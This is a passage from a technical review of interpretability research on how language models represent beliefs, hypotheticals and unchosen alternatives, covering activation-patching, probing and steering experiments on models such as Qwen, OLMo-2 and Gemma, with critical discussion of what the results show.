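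In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping along one learned direction made the model give a painting's colour in 88% of test cases. Two learned directions raised this to 97%, and four to 100%. But swapping along one random direction did so in 58%, because in this experiment a swap along almost any direction transferred some of the donor's colour. The evidence for a mechanism is therefore the learned directions' margin over 58%.

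### The value slot

For the belief paper, Steele and colleagues moved to models with 7 to 14 billion parameters because those with about 3 billion did not track characters' beliefs reliably. Each text gave the colour Anna thought the cup was and its real colour, in random order. The model then completed either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". Base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, tended to repeat the colour mentioned last, so the researchers first showed them a few worked examples in different wording.

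The researchers searched for directions at the colour word that controlled the answer about Anna. Without further training, the same directions worked almost as well at changing the answer about the cup's real colour. They should have had little effect if the model kept believed and real colours in separate formats. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the trained directions' effect on the answer about Anna, their effect on the answer about the real colour was 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 in Mistral-7B and 0.87 in OLMo-2-7B. The result held at five depths in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and with materials in place of colours in Qwen2.5-14B.

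Steele and colleagues call these directions the value slot. They found that the activations for the text's two colour words hold their colours in the same format. Each word has its own activation, so the slot is not a single container.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at least, the colour word carries information about whether the colour is believed or real. A probe on the colour words distinguished belief clauses from reality clauses with perfect accuracy at every layer from 1 to 28, while probes trained on shuffled labels were near chance. The slot is neutral only in the sense that swapping its contents changes believed and real colours alike. A defender of tags can therefore argue that the tag is stored separately from the colour, in directions that the swap does not change. If the model has to find the right colour word to answer a question, that word presumably has to carry some information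 that identifies it.

The slot also holds values that the model has to work out. In one kind of text, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna, so Carol should think it is blue. Changing which painter Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99% of cases. When the text simply stated what a character believed, adding a clause about what she could see changed nothing. Yet in the base models, directions trained on stated beliefs controlled inferred ones at 0.74 to 0.97 of full strength, and directions trained on inferred beliefs controlled stated ones about as well. Instruction training made this transfer less symmetric in Qwen2.5-7B, where directions for stated beliefs controlled inferred ones at only 0.47 of full strength.

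This matters for supposition because the Possible World Box has to hold conclusions as well as premises. The mental-spaces paper ran a similar comparison for hypotheticals on Qwen2.5-14B, where the model had to choose a colour according to which branch of a conditional applied. Directions for inferred colours controlled stated colours at 0.86, but directions for stated colours controlled inferred ones at only 0.33. The two figures were about equal in Mistral-Small-24B, so the imbalance may be specific to Qwen2.5-14B. Both models represented stated and inferred colours in overlapping directions.

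### The router

Since the slot doesn't separate the colour Anna believes from the real one, Steele and colleagues looked at the end of the question instead. They gave the model the text in which Anna believes a red cup is blue, followed by the neutral opening "The cup is", which models usually complete with the real colour. Then they copied in a small part of the activation from a text in which someone believes a different object is, say, green.

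The third colour shows whether the copied part carried a colour or an instruction to read the believed colour. A colour would change the answer to "green", while an instruction would change it to "blue", which the donor text never mentioned. The models answered "blue" in 100% of test cases. Copying from a text about a real colour changed answers about a belief to the cup's real colour, also in 100% of cases.

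Steele and colleagues call the directions that do this a router. The belief and reality tasks have different routers. Using the belief router for the reality task, or the reverse, recovered at most 0.20 of the effect in the primary results. The belief paper gives a maximum of 0.28 over some further Qwen runs, although none of the individual figures it lists for them exceeds 0.20. All of these values are below the limit of 0.30 that the researchers had set before running Mistral and OLMo-2. In those two models, the wrong router recovered almost none of the effect. The belief router in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also worked when the text said that Anna "reckons" or "is convinced" instead of "believes", so it does not depend on one verb.

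A model can keep two values apart by storing them in the same format at different words and selecting between them when it answers, so these results don't require separate stores for beliefs and possibilities. Nichols and Stich could accept that, since their Possible World Box need not have its own location. But they define the box by its causal role, and selecting a colour to report is a small part of that role.

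### Hypotheticals, paintings and yesterday

The mental-spaces paper asks whether one mechanism selects values in every kind of context. Steele and colleagues trained eight directions to control an object's colour in one context, such as "If things were different, the flower would be white". They then used these directions in texts about what Alice believes, what a painting shows or what was true yesterday. To summarise how well this worked, they computed a transfer index:

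index = (F_other − F_random) / (F_own − F_random)

F_other is the share of answers that the directions change in contexts they were not trained on, F_own is the share they change in the context they were trained on, and F_random is the share that random directions change. If these were 82%, 100% and 35%, the index would be (0.82 − 0.35) / (1.00 − 0.35), or about 0.72.

| Model | Transfer index, average of three runs | Range |
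|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

The researchers had set 0.7 beforehand as the threshold for a single causal mechanism. Qwen and Falcon3 met it on average but not in every run. Directions trained on the past also controlled statements about the future, which were not used in training, in 81% to 90% of cases. Random directions did so in about 30%. In all three models, directions trained on paintings transferred less well than the others.

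Transfer between belief and hypotheticals was slightly higher than the average between different classes of context, so belief had no special status. This fits Fauconnier's theory of mental spaces better than the standard view in formal semantics, which holds that belief reports differ in kind from hypotheticals.

The same result counts against calling this machinery a Possible World Box. The machinery handles a statement about the past, "yesterday the cup was blue", in the same way as a counterfactual, "if things were different, the cup would be blue", so it does not mark content as unbelieved.

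The transfer could also have a simpler explanation. The directions may carry colours whatever the context, and so work in every context. The test with a mismatched donor colour is evidence against this for paintings, beliefs and several nested contexts. For paintings, the donor's colour appeared in at most 13% of answers in three sizes of Qwen. But these tests examined each context separately, so they don't establish what carried over from one context to another. It is also a little worrying that the best evidence for a shared selector, the highest index, comes from Pythia, which can hardly select a context. In a different test, which asked for an object's colour in one of up to four contexts, Pythia answered no better than chance.

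The models did badly on one expression of possibility, "might believe". When a text said that someone believed the cup was red but might believe it was blue, they often answered "red" when asked what she might believe. They gave between 40% and 96% of the probability to the colour she believed the cup to be. Steele and colleagues take this to mean that the models collapse the possible onto the actual. However, "red" is not clearly wrong, because whatever someone believes is also something she might believe. A text saying that she might believe the cup is blue *instead* would be a fairer test.

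### How shared is the router?

The two papers seem to disagree. In the belief paper, the router for belief hardly works for reality, while in the mental-spaces paper, directions trained on one context work for nearly all the others. Steele and colleagues reply that the mental-spaces paper found sharing among contexts that depart from present reality, whereas the belief paper found a separation between one such context and reality. On this view, a model has a common way of leaving the default context and a different way of returning to it. They leave open whether the routers for two non-actual contexts would separate if tested as a pair.

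One of their own experiments doesn't fit the reply very well. It used texts that gave both Alice's past belief about the cup and her present one. The router for each belief worked perfectly in its own context but never selected the other belief. Both of these are belief contexts, so the difference between reality and everything else cannot explain why they have separate routers.

The difference probably comes partly from what the training rewards. If a text contrasts a hypothetical colour with a real one, the search finds whatever distinguishes the hypothetical from reality, and much of this may be common to dreams and beliefs. If a text contrasts a past belief with a present one, the search has to find what distinguishes past from present, because both are beliefs. Steele and colleagues acknowledge something close to this when they say that training isolates the modifier "by construction".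 "Router" would then refer to a different set of directions in each experiment, depending on the alternatives being contrasted. The models also differ, since the transfer results come from base models with about 3 billion parameters and the past-belief results mostly from larger, instruction-trained ones.

The geometry is compatible with a mixture of shared and separate parts. Steele and colleagues compared the directions from reality to each of ten contexts and found that one component common to all of them accounted for about 40% of the variation. The rest was specific to particular types of context. A Possible World Box would need a similar mixture, because it has to treat all suppositions alike as non-beliefs while keeping the supposition that the cup is red separate from the supposition that it is green.

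Nested contexts give the clearest evidence that the value slot and the router are separate parts. For a painting of a photograph, or a painting within somebody's belief, the models used the ordinary value slot but a new router. The same seems true of what Anna thinks Ben thinks, although the evidence for the slot and the evidence for the router come from different models. A person who supposes that Anna supposes something needs a similar arrangement, which the original theory of the Possible World Box barely addresses.

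Researchers could settle this by giving the cup three colours at once: one in reality, one in a painting and one in a hypothetical. They could then train one router for the painting and another for the hypothetical, and test whether either selects the other's colour. Strong transfer would mean that the model has a general selector for non-actual contexts, while no transfer would mean that the high index in the mental-spaces paper reflects only what separates each context from reality.

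### Reporting a colour and reasoning from it

The mental-spaces paper also tests whether models draw conclusions from a colour, using a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. Each text described only one context. The researchers trained one set of directions to change the colour the model reported and another to change who received the object.

| Model | Directions trained to change | Reported colour changed | Recipient changed |
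|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Reported colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Recipient | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B | Reported colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B | Recipient | 29% | 100% |

Qwen would therefore report that a blue cup was red and still send it to Anna. The separation was much weaker in Falcon3, where changing the reported colour also changed the recipient about half the time. Pythia could not apply the rule, so its results don't show whether it has this separation. Each Qwen figure comes from a single training run, although the two sets of directions were close to perpendicular in both models.

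Steele and colleagues conclude that the colour a model reports and the colour it reasons with are causally separate, but the data also fit a more modest reading. The directions that change the recipient might encode the recipient itself, or only the object's membership in the red-or-brown group, rather than a specific colour. Either would explain why swapping them so rarely changed the reported colour. In that case, the model would represent one colour and a conclusion already drawn from it. This would not explain the zero in the table's first row, because changing a colour before the model draws its conclusion should change the conclusion too. Perhaps the intervention, at layer 34 of 36, came after the model had worked out the recipient.

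This matters for the account's second prediction, that the same inferences work on supposed and believed content. The value slot shows a common format for answering questions about colours, but at least in Qwen, controlling those answers does not also control inferences. The sorting-rule texts don't show whether directions learned from real cups would redirect supposed cups, because each text described only one context.

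### Re-reading the text

Steele and colleagues infer that the models seem to retrieve a supposed fact from the original sentence when a question calls for it, rather than holding it until it is no longer needed, as a workspace would. In the mental-spaces paper, a text describes two objects, such as a cup and a bowl, each with a real colour and a painted one, and then mentions one of them again. If the model carried each object's colours forward, a probe at the second mention of the cup should find the cup's colours much more easily than the bowl's. The advantage was only seven percentage points in Qwen and nine in Pythia, and it vanished after about 16 sentences of filler.

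In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) had already described how such retrieval could work. They studied a much larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using short stories. In one example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The correct answer to "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" is "coffee". If neither character can see the other, the correct answer to the same question about the bottle is "unknown".

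According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first labels the characters, objects and drinks by order of appearance, so Bob, the bottle and beer are each labelled as the first of their kind. At the word "coffee", it stores the label *second drink* alongside the labels of Carla and the cup, which act as an address. When the model reads the question, it copies the labels of Carla and the cup to the end of the question. Attention matches these copies to the address and retrieves the label *second drink*. The model then uses that label to find the second drink and retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback.

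Their best evidence comes from patching. They paired the story with another in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are different, so the correct answer is "tea". Then they copied the activation at the last token of this story's prompt into the run on the original story. Copying after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", which shows that the model had already retrieved the word by then. Copying between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is not the correct answer for either story. This would happen if the activation contained the label *first drink*, which the model then applied to the original story, where the first drink is beer.

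A third lookback handles what characters can see. If the text says that Carla can observe Bob, the model attaches a label to that sentence and later uses the label to retrieve information about Bob's actions. Between layers 24 and 31, altering either the sentence or the question alone did not change the answer from "unknown" to a drink, but altering both did. This would be expected if the address and the pointer have to match.

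Lookbacks explain how a colour word can hold a neutral value and still be found. The label beside a value acts as a tag and the pointer at the end of the question acts as a selector, so a model can use both solutions that Steele and colleagues contrast. They suggest that their router may be close to the pointer but have not tested this. A test would require intervening on the attention computation itself, where the model compares pointers with addresses.

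The agreement is somewhat convincing because the teams used different models and different ways of finding the relevant directions. Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. But their stories are about characters who lack information, and contain no suppositions. The idea that "if" and "suppose" create addresses the way characters' names do is still a guess, though the transfer between belief and hypotheticals makes it a reasonable one.

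### Could the search have created the mechanism?

DAS finds directions that produce a chosen effect, but the model may not use those directions itself. DAS uses a linear map to convert activations into the coordinates in which the swap takes place. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem becomes extreme if this map can be any reversible function. Any algorithm can then be matched to any network under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that no layer loses information about the input.

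Sutter and colleagues used a task in which the network completes a sentence about one of two people giving something to the other, and the right answer is the recipient's name. They looked for a variable that records the order of the names. They measured success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output agrees with the hypothetical algorithm's. With a flexible map, they reached 100% on this measure in networks with random weights, which could not do the task.

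This does not refute the two preprints, because Steele and colleagues used linear maps, to which the theorem does not apply. In the same experiments, linear maps came close to perfect agreement only in the fully trained model. But they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so a linear search may also add something the model lacks. The flexible maps failed on names that were not in their training data, which suggests that good evidence should include tests on unseen words. Steele and colleagues tested new combinations of objects and colours, but drew them from a small fixed set of words. A harder test would be to train the value slot on colours and test it on materials. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model would also help.

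In their main reply, they ablated the router's directions in an ordinary run with no donor text, so the search could not have introduced anything from outside.

| Model | Question about | Correct before removal | Correct after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Belief | 96% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Reality | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Belief | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reality | 77% | 2% |

The models shifted towards the other context's colour, as expected if the router chooses between colours that remain available. Removing random directions, or the router for the other context, had little effect. If the router were an artefact of the search, I would expect removing it to leave ordinary answers mostly intact, so the shift is good evidence that the router is part of the model. The evidence is stronger for OLMo-2 than for Qwen, which was often wrong before the removal. This check covers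 only the belief and reality routers in two models, and there is no similar check for the value slot, the transfer across contexts or the sorting-rule directions.

Another control failed in Qwen, where copying the belief router into a question that was already about a belief partly disrupted the answer when it should have changed nothing. Steele and colleagues attribute this to donor texts that put the model into slightly unusual states. On Mistral, the result was too close to that of random directions to be informative. The router may also be a combination of simpler components. In the study that introduced DAS, directions that perfectly represented whether one word entails another turned out to consist of parts representing the individual words. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether a network has a unique explanation of this kind.

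The choice of models also limits these studies. The figures for transfer across contexts come from models of about 3 billion parameters, and an appendix to the belief paper reports that Qwen2.5-3B could not reliably distinguish a believed colour from a real one, even with worked examples. Larger models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 answer these questions almost perfectly, but their developers do not release the weights, so outside researchers cannot run the interventions on them. In the belief paper, Qwen2.5-7B met the accuracy requirements on only one of five samples of texts, while Qwen2.5-14B met them on all five.

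The texts are also very uniform. Most give one object two colours in two short sentences. Steele and colleagues varied the wording and in places the property, but they say that natural text is untested. Supposing that a war had ended differently means changing many connected beliefs, and these experiments don't require the model to do that.

No other team appears to have published a replication of either preprint. The nearest independent evidence is about belief. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on two small models while the models read stories about false beliefs. Changing activations along the probes' directions changed the models' answers, including on tasks the probes had not been trained for. However, the representation of a character's belief shifted with irrelevant changes to the prompt, while the representation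 of what was actually true was fairly stable. If the router behaves the same way, its perfect scores on uniform texts will not carry over to less uniform ones.

### How the five predictions fare

The best-supported prediction is that supposed and believed content share a format. Believed, real and inferred colours all use one value slot, in several models and at several depths, and hypothetical colours appear to use it too. So far, the evidence covers only how models report a colour, not how they draw conclusions from it.

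The account also predicted a general mark for content that the model considers without accepting. Steele and colleagues found an activation direction that separates "in reality" from "in the movie" across hair, wealth, height and other properties, so some marks are general across topics. But the mechanism they found for representing contexts handles the past like a hypothetical. It may contain a narrower mark that applies only to unbelieved content. To find one, researchers would need to train directions that separate hypotheticals from both the present and the past, then check whether those directions also pick out dreams and fiction.

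In the belief paper's texts, models kept the real colour and Anna's apart, giving one for the other in at most 3% of cases. But the texts are short and state the real colour outright, so the results don't show what a model would do if it had to remember the real colour from training, or if the text repeated the supposition many times.

The evidence supports persistence only in the sense that models can answer a question about a supposition several sentences later. They seem more likely to do this by going back to the text than by holding the premise in a workspace.

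These experiments did not test the prediction about choices, so they leave open whether a supposed consequence affects what a model decides to do. Sending a cup to Ben under a sorting rule is an inference, and the model was not choosing between actions or advising anyone.

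## Alternatives represented before an answer is given

In the cup experiments, the text supplied both colours and the question determined which one the model should report. A system that makes choices often has to come up with the alternatives itself. If the owner of the blue cup leaves it unpainted, nobody watching can tell whether she considered painting it. Similarly, when a model answers "blue", we can't tell from the answer whether it worked out what would follow from answering "red", represented "red" as a possible answer without inferring anything from it, or did neither.

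### Content, processing and guidance

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) divides the question into three claims. The content claim is that a system's activations contain information about what would happen if it took an action. The processing claim is that the system constructs or updates this information, for example by tracing a route step by step. The guidance claim is that the information contributes to the system's choice. Each claim needs its own evidence. The owner of the cup could know that red cups go to Ben without working out what would happen if she painted hers, and she could work that out and then decide by tossing a coin. The separate-workspace account is correct only if all three claims are true.

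Sion starts with a 2007 experiment in which Johnson and Redish recorded activity in the hippocampus, a brain region that represents an animal's location, as rats reached a fork in a maze. The location they decoded from it moved ahead of the rat, sometimes down one path and then down the other. Rats often pause at such forks and look each way, but the pause alone does not show what the rats are representing. Sion warns against assuming that anything similar happens across the layers of a neural network.

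### Planned rhymes

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations into features, each of which responds mainly to one recognisable thing. Although the model produces one token at a time, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line.

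Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit", its next choice. When they instead suppressed the feature for words that rhyme with "it", the line ended with "jaguar". They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" to 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time, usually after rewriting the rest of the line to lead up to it. In the carrot poem, the interventions worked only at the line break.

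This is good evidence that the word the model chose guided the line from the start. The evidence about "habit" is weaker. "Habit" was active before the model wrote the line, and the model used it when "rabbit" was removed, so it was a usable alternative. But the experiment doesn't show that the model worked out how a line ending in "habit" would go, or compared the two lines. Two words active at different strengths would give the same results. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

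Inserting a word provides less evidence about alternatives than suppressing one, because the model may not have been considering the inserted word. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar test on 23 models, using questions that suggest a noun without mentioning it. The researchers took the average difference in activation between questions about two nouns and added it while the model processed a new question, for example to move the answer from "an eye" towards "heart". This reliably made the target noun more frequent, and usually worked best when applied at the last word of the question. An upcoming answer can therefore be altered before the model starts to write it, but this doesn't show that the model was already considering "heart".

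### Unused paths through a graph

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that writes one correct answer has already encoded another while reading the prompt. They trained small networks to find paths through graphs. Each prompt listed connections between numbered nodes in random order, and the network had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. If the connections included 1–11, 11–8, 8–2, 1–17, 17–13 and 13–2, then "1 11 8 2" and "1 17 13 2" were both correct. Every puzzle had two correct paths and an incorrect decoy path that shared no nodes with them.

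A probe trained to name the other path might learn to solve the puzzle itself. To avoid this, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained a different kind of network, a vector-quantised variational autoencoder, to compress the activations. It reduces everything the model computed over the prompt, apart from the last layer, to a single entry in a fixed codebook, then tries to reconstruct the activations from that entry. Its training never mentions alternative paths. A separate autoencoder turns each whole path into a code of its own. The researchers then measured the mutual information between the prompt's code Z and a path's code Y:

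I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) log [p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y))]

Mutual information is zero when the two codes are independent, and it grows as knowing one makes the other easier to predict. The paper divides the mutual information for the correct path the network didn't write by the mutual information for the decoy. A ratio above one means the prompt's code carries more information about the unwritten correct path than about the decoy.

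The ratio can be large even when both relationships are weak. Suppose each code has two equally common values. If the prompt's code predicts the alternative path's code 75% of the time, the two codes share 0.19 bits of information. If it predicts the decoy's code 60% of the time, those two share 0.03 bits. The ratio is then 6.5.

The researchers compared networks trained in the usual way, to predict the next token, with networks trained to predict several upcoming tokens at once. They calculated the ratios only from puzzles that the network solved.

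| Puzzle | Training objective | Alternative-to-decoy ratio | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths of four nodes | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Paths of four nodes | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Paths of six nodes | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Paths of six nodes | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above one, but the ratios for the longer paths are much closer to one. Neither training objective did better on both puzzles. On each puzzle, the more accurate network had the higher ratio. This is consistent with the researchers' suggestion that solving the task well is associated with keeping track of alternatives, but four averages are not enough to establish it.

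These results support the content claim and leave the other two open. The network might only mark every node from which the goal can be reached. By working backwards from node 2, it could pick out both correct paths and exclude a decoy that never gets there, without treating either path as an option. In the four-node puzzles, the prompt's activations carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, which hints that the network works backwards. Looking ahead also depends on the task. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained networks on sentences from an artificial grammar, the information about upcoming tokens fell to about a fifth of its initial level by the tenth token. The measure is an average over many puzzles, so it can't show what a network represented in any one of them. The researchers also did not change the activations to see whether the unused path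 affected the answer.

### Two answers in one activation

Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, tested whether an answer that a model doesn't give is still usable. Their prompts name two countries, such as France and Germany, and ask for the capital of the first or the second. Neither capital appears in the text, so the model has to supply it. It could recall only the one it needs, or it could recall both and select between them. Steele and colleagues had found that a model selects between colours, but in their work the text supplied the colours.

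The main experiment used the base version of Qwen2.5-3B. Wei and colleagues fitted linear maps that read four things from the activation at the end of the question: the two countries, the first capital, the second capital, and which country the question asked about. At layer 26 of 36, they changed only the part of the activation that encoded which country was asked about, setting it to the value for the other country. This moved the answer further towards the other capital than any control change did on 37 of 40 questions in one validation group and all 44 in the other. The readings of the countries and capitals changed no more than they did under random edits.

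This doesn't yet show that both capitals were available, because an edit could make the model abandon Paris and start recalling Berlin. Wei and colleagues therefore continued the computation twice from the same edited state. At a later layer, they moved the selection towards the first country in one continuation and towards the second in the other, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. A question passed only if the two continuations gave the two capitals, both changes beat their controls, and the readings of the capitals stayed stable.

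| Layer at which the continuations diverge | Passes in group A (of 40) | Passes in group B (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 25 | 34 |
| 28 | 28 | 34 |
| 29 | 24 | 32 |

The researchers had required 60% in both groups at three layers, and 24 out of 40 meets that exactly. By contrast, an edit in the first layer, at the word "first" or "second", changed the model's answer, but restoring the original selection at layers 15 to 19 recovered the original capital on at most two of 40 questions and one of 44. Reversing a selection therefore doesn't always bring back the other answer, which makes the late result more informative. The last seven or so layers could still be recalling a capital afresh when the selection changes, although the stable readings make this less likely.

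None of the three instruction-tuned models that Wei and colleagues tested on capitals reached the two-continuation test. In Qwen, they found no layer where changing the selection reliably changed the answer without disturbing the rest. Llama passed the screening test at two layers and missed a third by one question. Gemma needed 32 passes out of 52 at each of three layers in both validation groups. It scored 32, 32 and 31 in one group and 31, 31 and 29 in the other. Because these failures were so narrow, I would not conclude that instruction tuning removes the ability, but the positive result rests on one small model and one kind of question.

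The test also does not show that the model weighs options. Berlin is the correct answer to a different question, and the model may recall it automatically on reading "Germany". Repeating the test on questions with several defensible answers would show whether a model also keeps other answers it could have given to the question it was asked.

### Supporting and eliminating options

A model answering a multiple-choice question sees all the options and can be asked to pick either the correct ones or the incorrect ones. Both tasks have the same answer key, but models often answer them inconsistently. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the two instructions produce different internal states. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in this instruction and ended each prompt with an extra token that had no learned meaning, so that its activation would depend on the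 text before it.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GLM-4-9B, the activations at this token differed most clearly between instructions in the middle layers. Gao and colleagues then reran each prompt, replacing its activation in those layers with the one from its partner prompt. They tested the models on a subset of the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and on Chinese medical questions. Overlap in the table is the number of questions a model got right under both instructions, divided by the number it got right under at least one.

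| Model | Questions | Accuracy when supporting | Accuracy when eliminating | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% | 75.5% → 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Medical | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% | 78.1% → 81.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | General | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% | 73.0% → 78.2% |
| GLM-4-9B | Medical | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% | 78.7% → 82.5% |

Replacing the activation with zeros or random numbers disrupted the responses much more, and making the same swap at the last ordinary token of the prompt hardly changed them. The activation at the extra token therefore affects the answer. But when the researchers moved this token to earlier positions, more than 95% of responses were incoherent or invalid, so the effect depends heavily on the token's position.

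Accuracy rose in both directions, which is odd. If the swapped activation carried only the instruction, a model that received the elimination state should start listing wrong options when asked for the right one. The activation must also carry something about the question, and the swap may work a little like a second opinion. However, Gao and colleagues compared it with voting across prompts and concluded that it does more than combine answers. Swapping in the elimination state from an unrelated question would help separate the two explanations. Either way, the study identifies a state associated with a way of approaching the options, but it doesn't show whether the model represents each rejected option or what would follow from choosing it.

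### Answers the model would give on another attempt

A model that picks its words partly at random might answer the same question "blue" 60 times out of 100, "green" 30 times and "red" 10 times. If its activations before the first word of an answer predicted this whole distribution, they would contain information about answers it didn't give that time. Several studies come close to testing this.

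*What Am I Missing?* (2026) describes a probe that predicts how often a model's repeated attempts at a problem will be correct. Its predictions were reasonably well calibrated, and more so in larger models. But a model that is right in 60 of 100 attempts could have given the same wrong answer 40 times or 40 different wrong answers, so the probe doesn't show which alternatives the model had. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) found that a model's activations before it has produced any output can predict what it will go on to do many tokens later, such as declining to answer or breaking a required format.

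*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples of how a word that a model doesn't choose can change its solution to a problem. The researchers weakened a direction in the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that reflects how common each word is in general, and compared how the model solved school maths problems before and after the change. In one problem, the original model put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and left the birthday host out of the calculation. The altered model wrote "invited" at that point, included the host and got the right answer. In each example, the original model ranked the better word second or third.

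So the word was available, but the model may have worked out the rest of the solution only after writing that word. The researchers present the examples as illustrations and did not trace what caused the change. Models can also write out alternatives in their reasoning, which is separate from what they represent before they write anything.

### A route the model doesn't take

Sion's own experiments test the content claim on consequences rather than single words. The prompt describes a maze as a list of rules linking labelled places, with rewards at the ends of the routes. The model must choose between two first moves by answering only "A" or "B". Several models could barely do this. Qwen3-4B got nine of 16 two-step mazes right, and two models of about 32 billion parameters got 61% and 55%. Sion used Gemma-4-31B-it because it solved all 60 two-step mazes and 48 of 60 four-step ones.

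The plan was to record Gemma's activation just before it answered and train a probe to identify a place on the route it had rejected. The first target was the last place on that route, but in all 300 trial mazes this place had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could find it without tracing any route. Sion changed the target to the place two steps along the rejected route, which the probe had to pick from six candidates.

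Sion fixed the probe and the criterion for success before opening a sealed set of test mazes. The mazes came in pairs with different rejected routes, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right about both. Random guessing would get 2.8% of pairs right (1/6 × 1/6). The probe got 2.0% of 293 pairs right, while a baseline that used seven simple text features plus the model's choice got 19.5%. The probe had to beat four baselines and beat only one, so it failed the preregistered test.

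This failure reflects a problem with the probe, so it isn't evidence that Gemma represents nothing about the route it rejects. When Sion checked the probe on easier targets, it couldn't reliably identify even the place that the chosen move leads to, which the prompt states outright. The probe matched the model's activation against a fixed vector for each label, taken from before the model had read the label in context, and these vectors were almost useless. Simpler probes could read the model's choice from its activations with at least 97% accuracy and the difference between the rewards with about 93%.

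### Finding the route by elimination

Sion next replaced the fixed vectors with activations recorded as the model read each label in the prompt. In about 69% of maze pairs, the best version of the new probe identified the place on the rejected route in both mazes, which appears to be the missing evidence.

Each of these mazes had only two places at the second step, one on the chosen route and one on the rejected route, so a probe that recognised the chosen place could identify the other by elimination, even if the model did not represent the rejected place. Sion built a control that did this, and it succeeded on 82% of pairs, better than the probe that looked for the rejected place directly. An experiment on the cup would have the same flaw if "blue" and "red" were the only possible answers, because identifying "blue" as the choice would also identify "red" as the alternative. More data would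 not have fixed the problem, so Sion cancelled the planned confirmatory test and redesigned the mazes.

### Two mazes and a bound of 0.5

In the new design, the rejected route has its own fork. Suppose move A leads to the best reward, while move B leads to a fork between two places called Kite and Lamp. One place leads to a smaller reward, and the other leads to a dead end along a path of the same length. A second maze swaps the roles of Kite and Lamp and leaves route A unchanged.

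| | Maze 1 | Maze 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best first move | A | A |
| Kite leads to | a reward | a dead end |
| Lamp leads to | a dead end | a reward |
| Correct answer for the rejected route | Kite | Lamp |

Knowing that the model chose A no longer helps identify the place that continues. Sion also put the labels in the prompt before the lines that differ between the mazes. Since the model cannot attend to later tokens, the activations at "Kite" and "Lamp" should be the same in both mazes, and Sion confirmed that they matched exactly.

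We can now work out how well a decoder could do from the model's choice, the two labels and the activations at those labels. All of its inputs are the same in both mazes, so it must give the same answer in both. If it answers "Kite", it is right about maze 1 and wrong about maze 2. Choosing at random doesn't help either. If it answers "Kite" with probability q and "Lamp" with probability 1 − q, its expected accuracy over the pair is

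½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

Any score above 0.5 must therefore come from something else. The probe also receives the activation just before the answer, which could contain the missing information because it comes after the lines that differ.

Sion scored the probe on each maze separately, with chance at 0.5. The original plan was to count a pair as a success when the probe was right about both mazes, with chance at 0.25. That baseline is too low for a probe that always gives different answers for the two mazes but assigns them at random. Such a probe is right about both mazes half the time and wrong about both the other half, so it scores 0.5 on pairs. In a simulation of this case, the planned test gave a false positive every time. Sion corrected the scoring before collecting the data.

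On the first set of new mazes, the probe's accuracy for the rejected route was 0.479. However, the probe failed a sensitivity check because it identified the first place on the chosen route only 40% of the time, below the required 80%. Sion counted the result as inconclusive and collected more mazes. The probe then passed the check.

| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First place on the chosen route, from twelve candidates | 0.886 |
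| Which place continues the chosen route | 0.756 |
| Which place continues the rejected route, with labels before the lines that differ | 0.521 |
| Which place continues the rejected route, with labels after some of those lines | 0.703 |

The 0.521 has a p-value of 0.18, so a probe with no relevant information would do at least this well about 18% of the time. Sion therefore reports no detectable information about the rejected route in the condition designed to isolate it. The result is exploratory because Sion did not repeat it on a sealed test set.

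### Why the null result does not show absence

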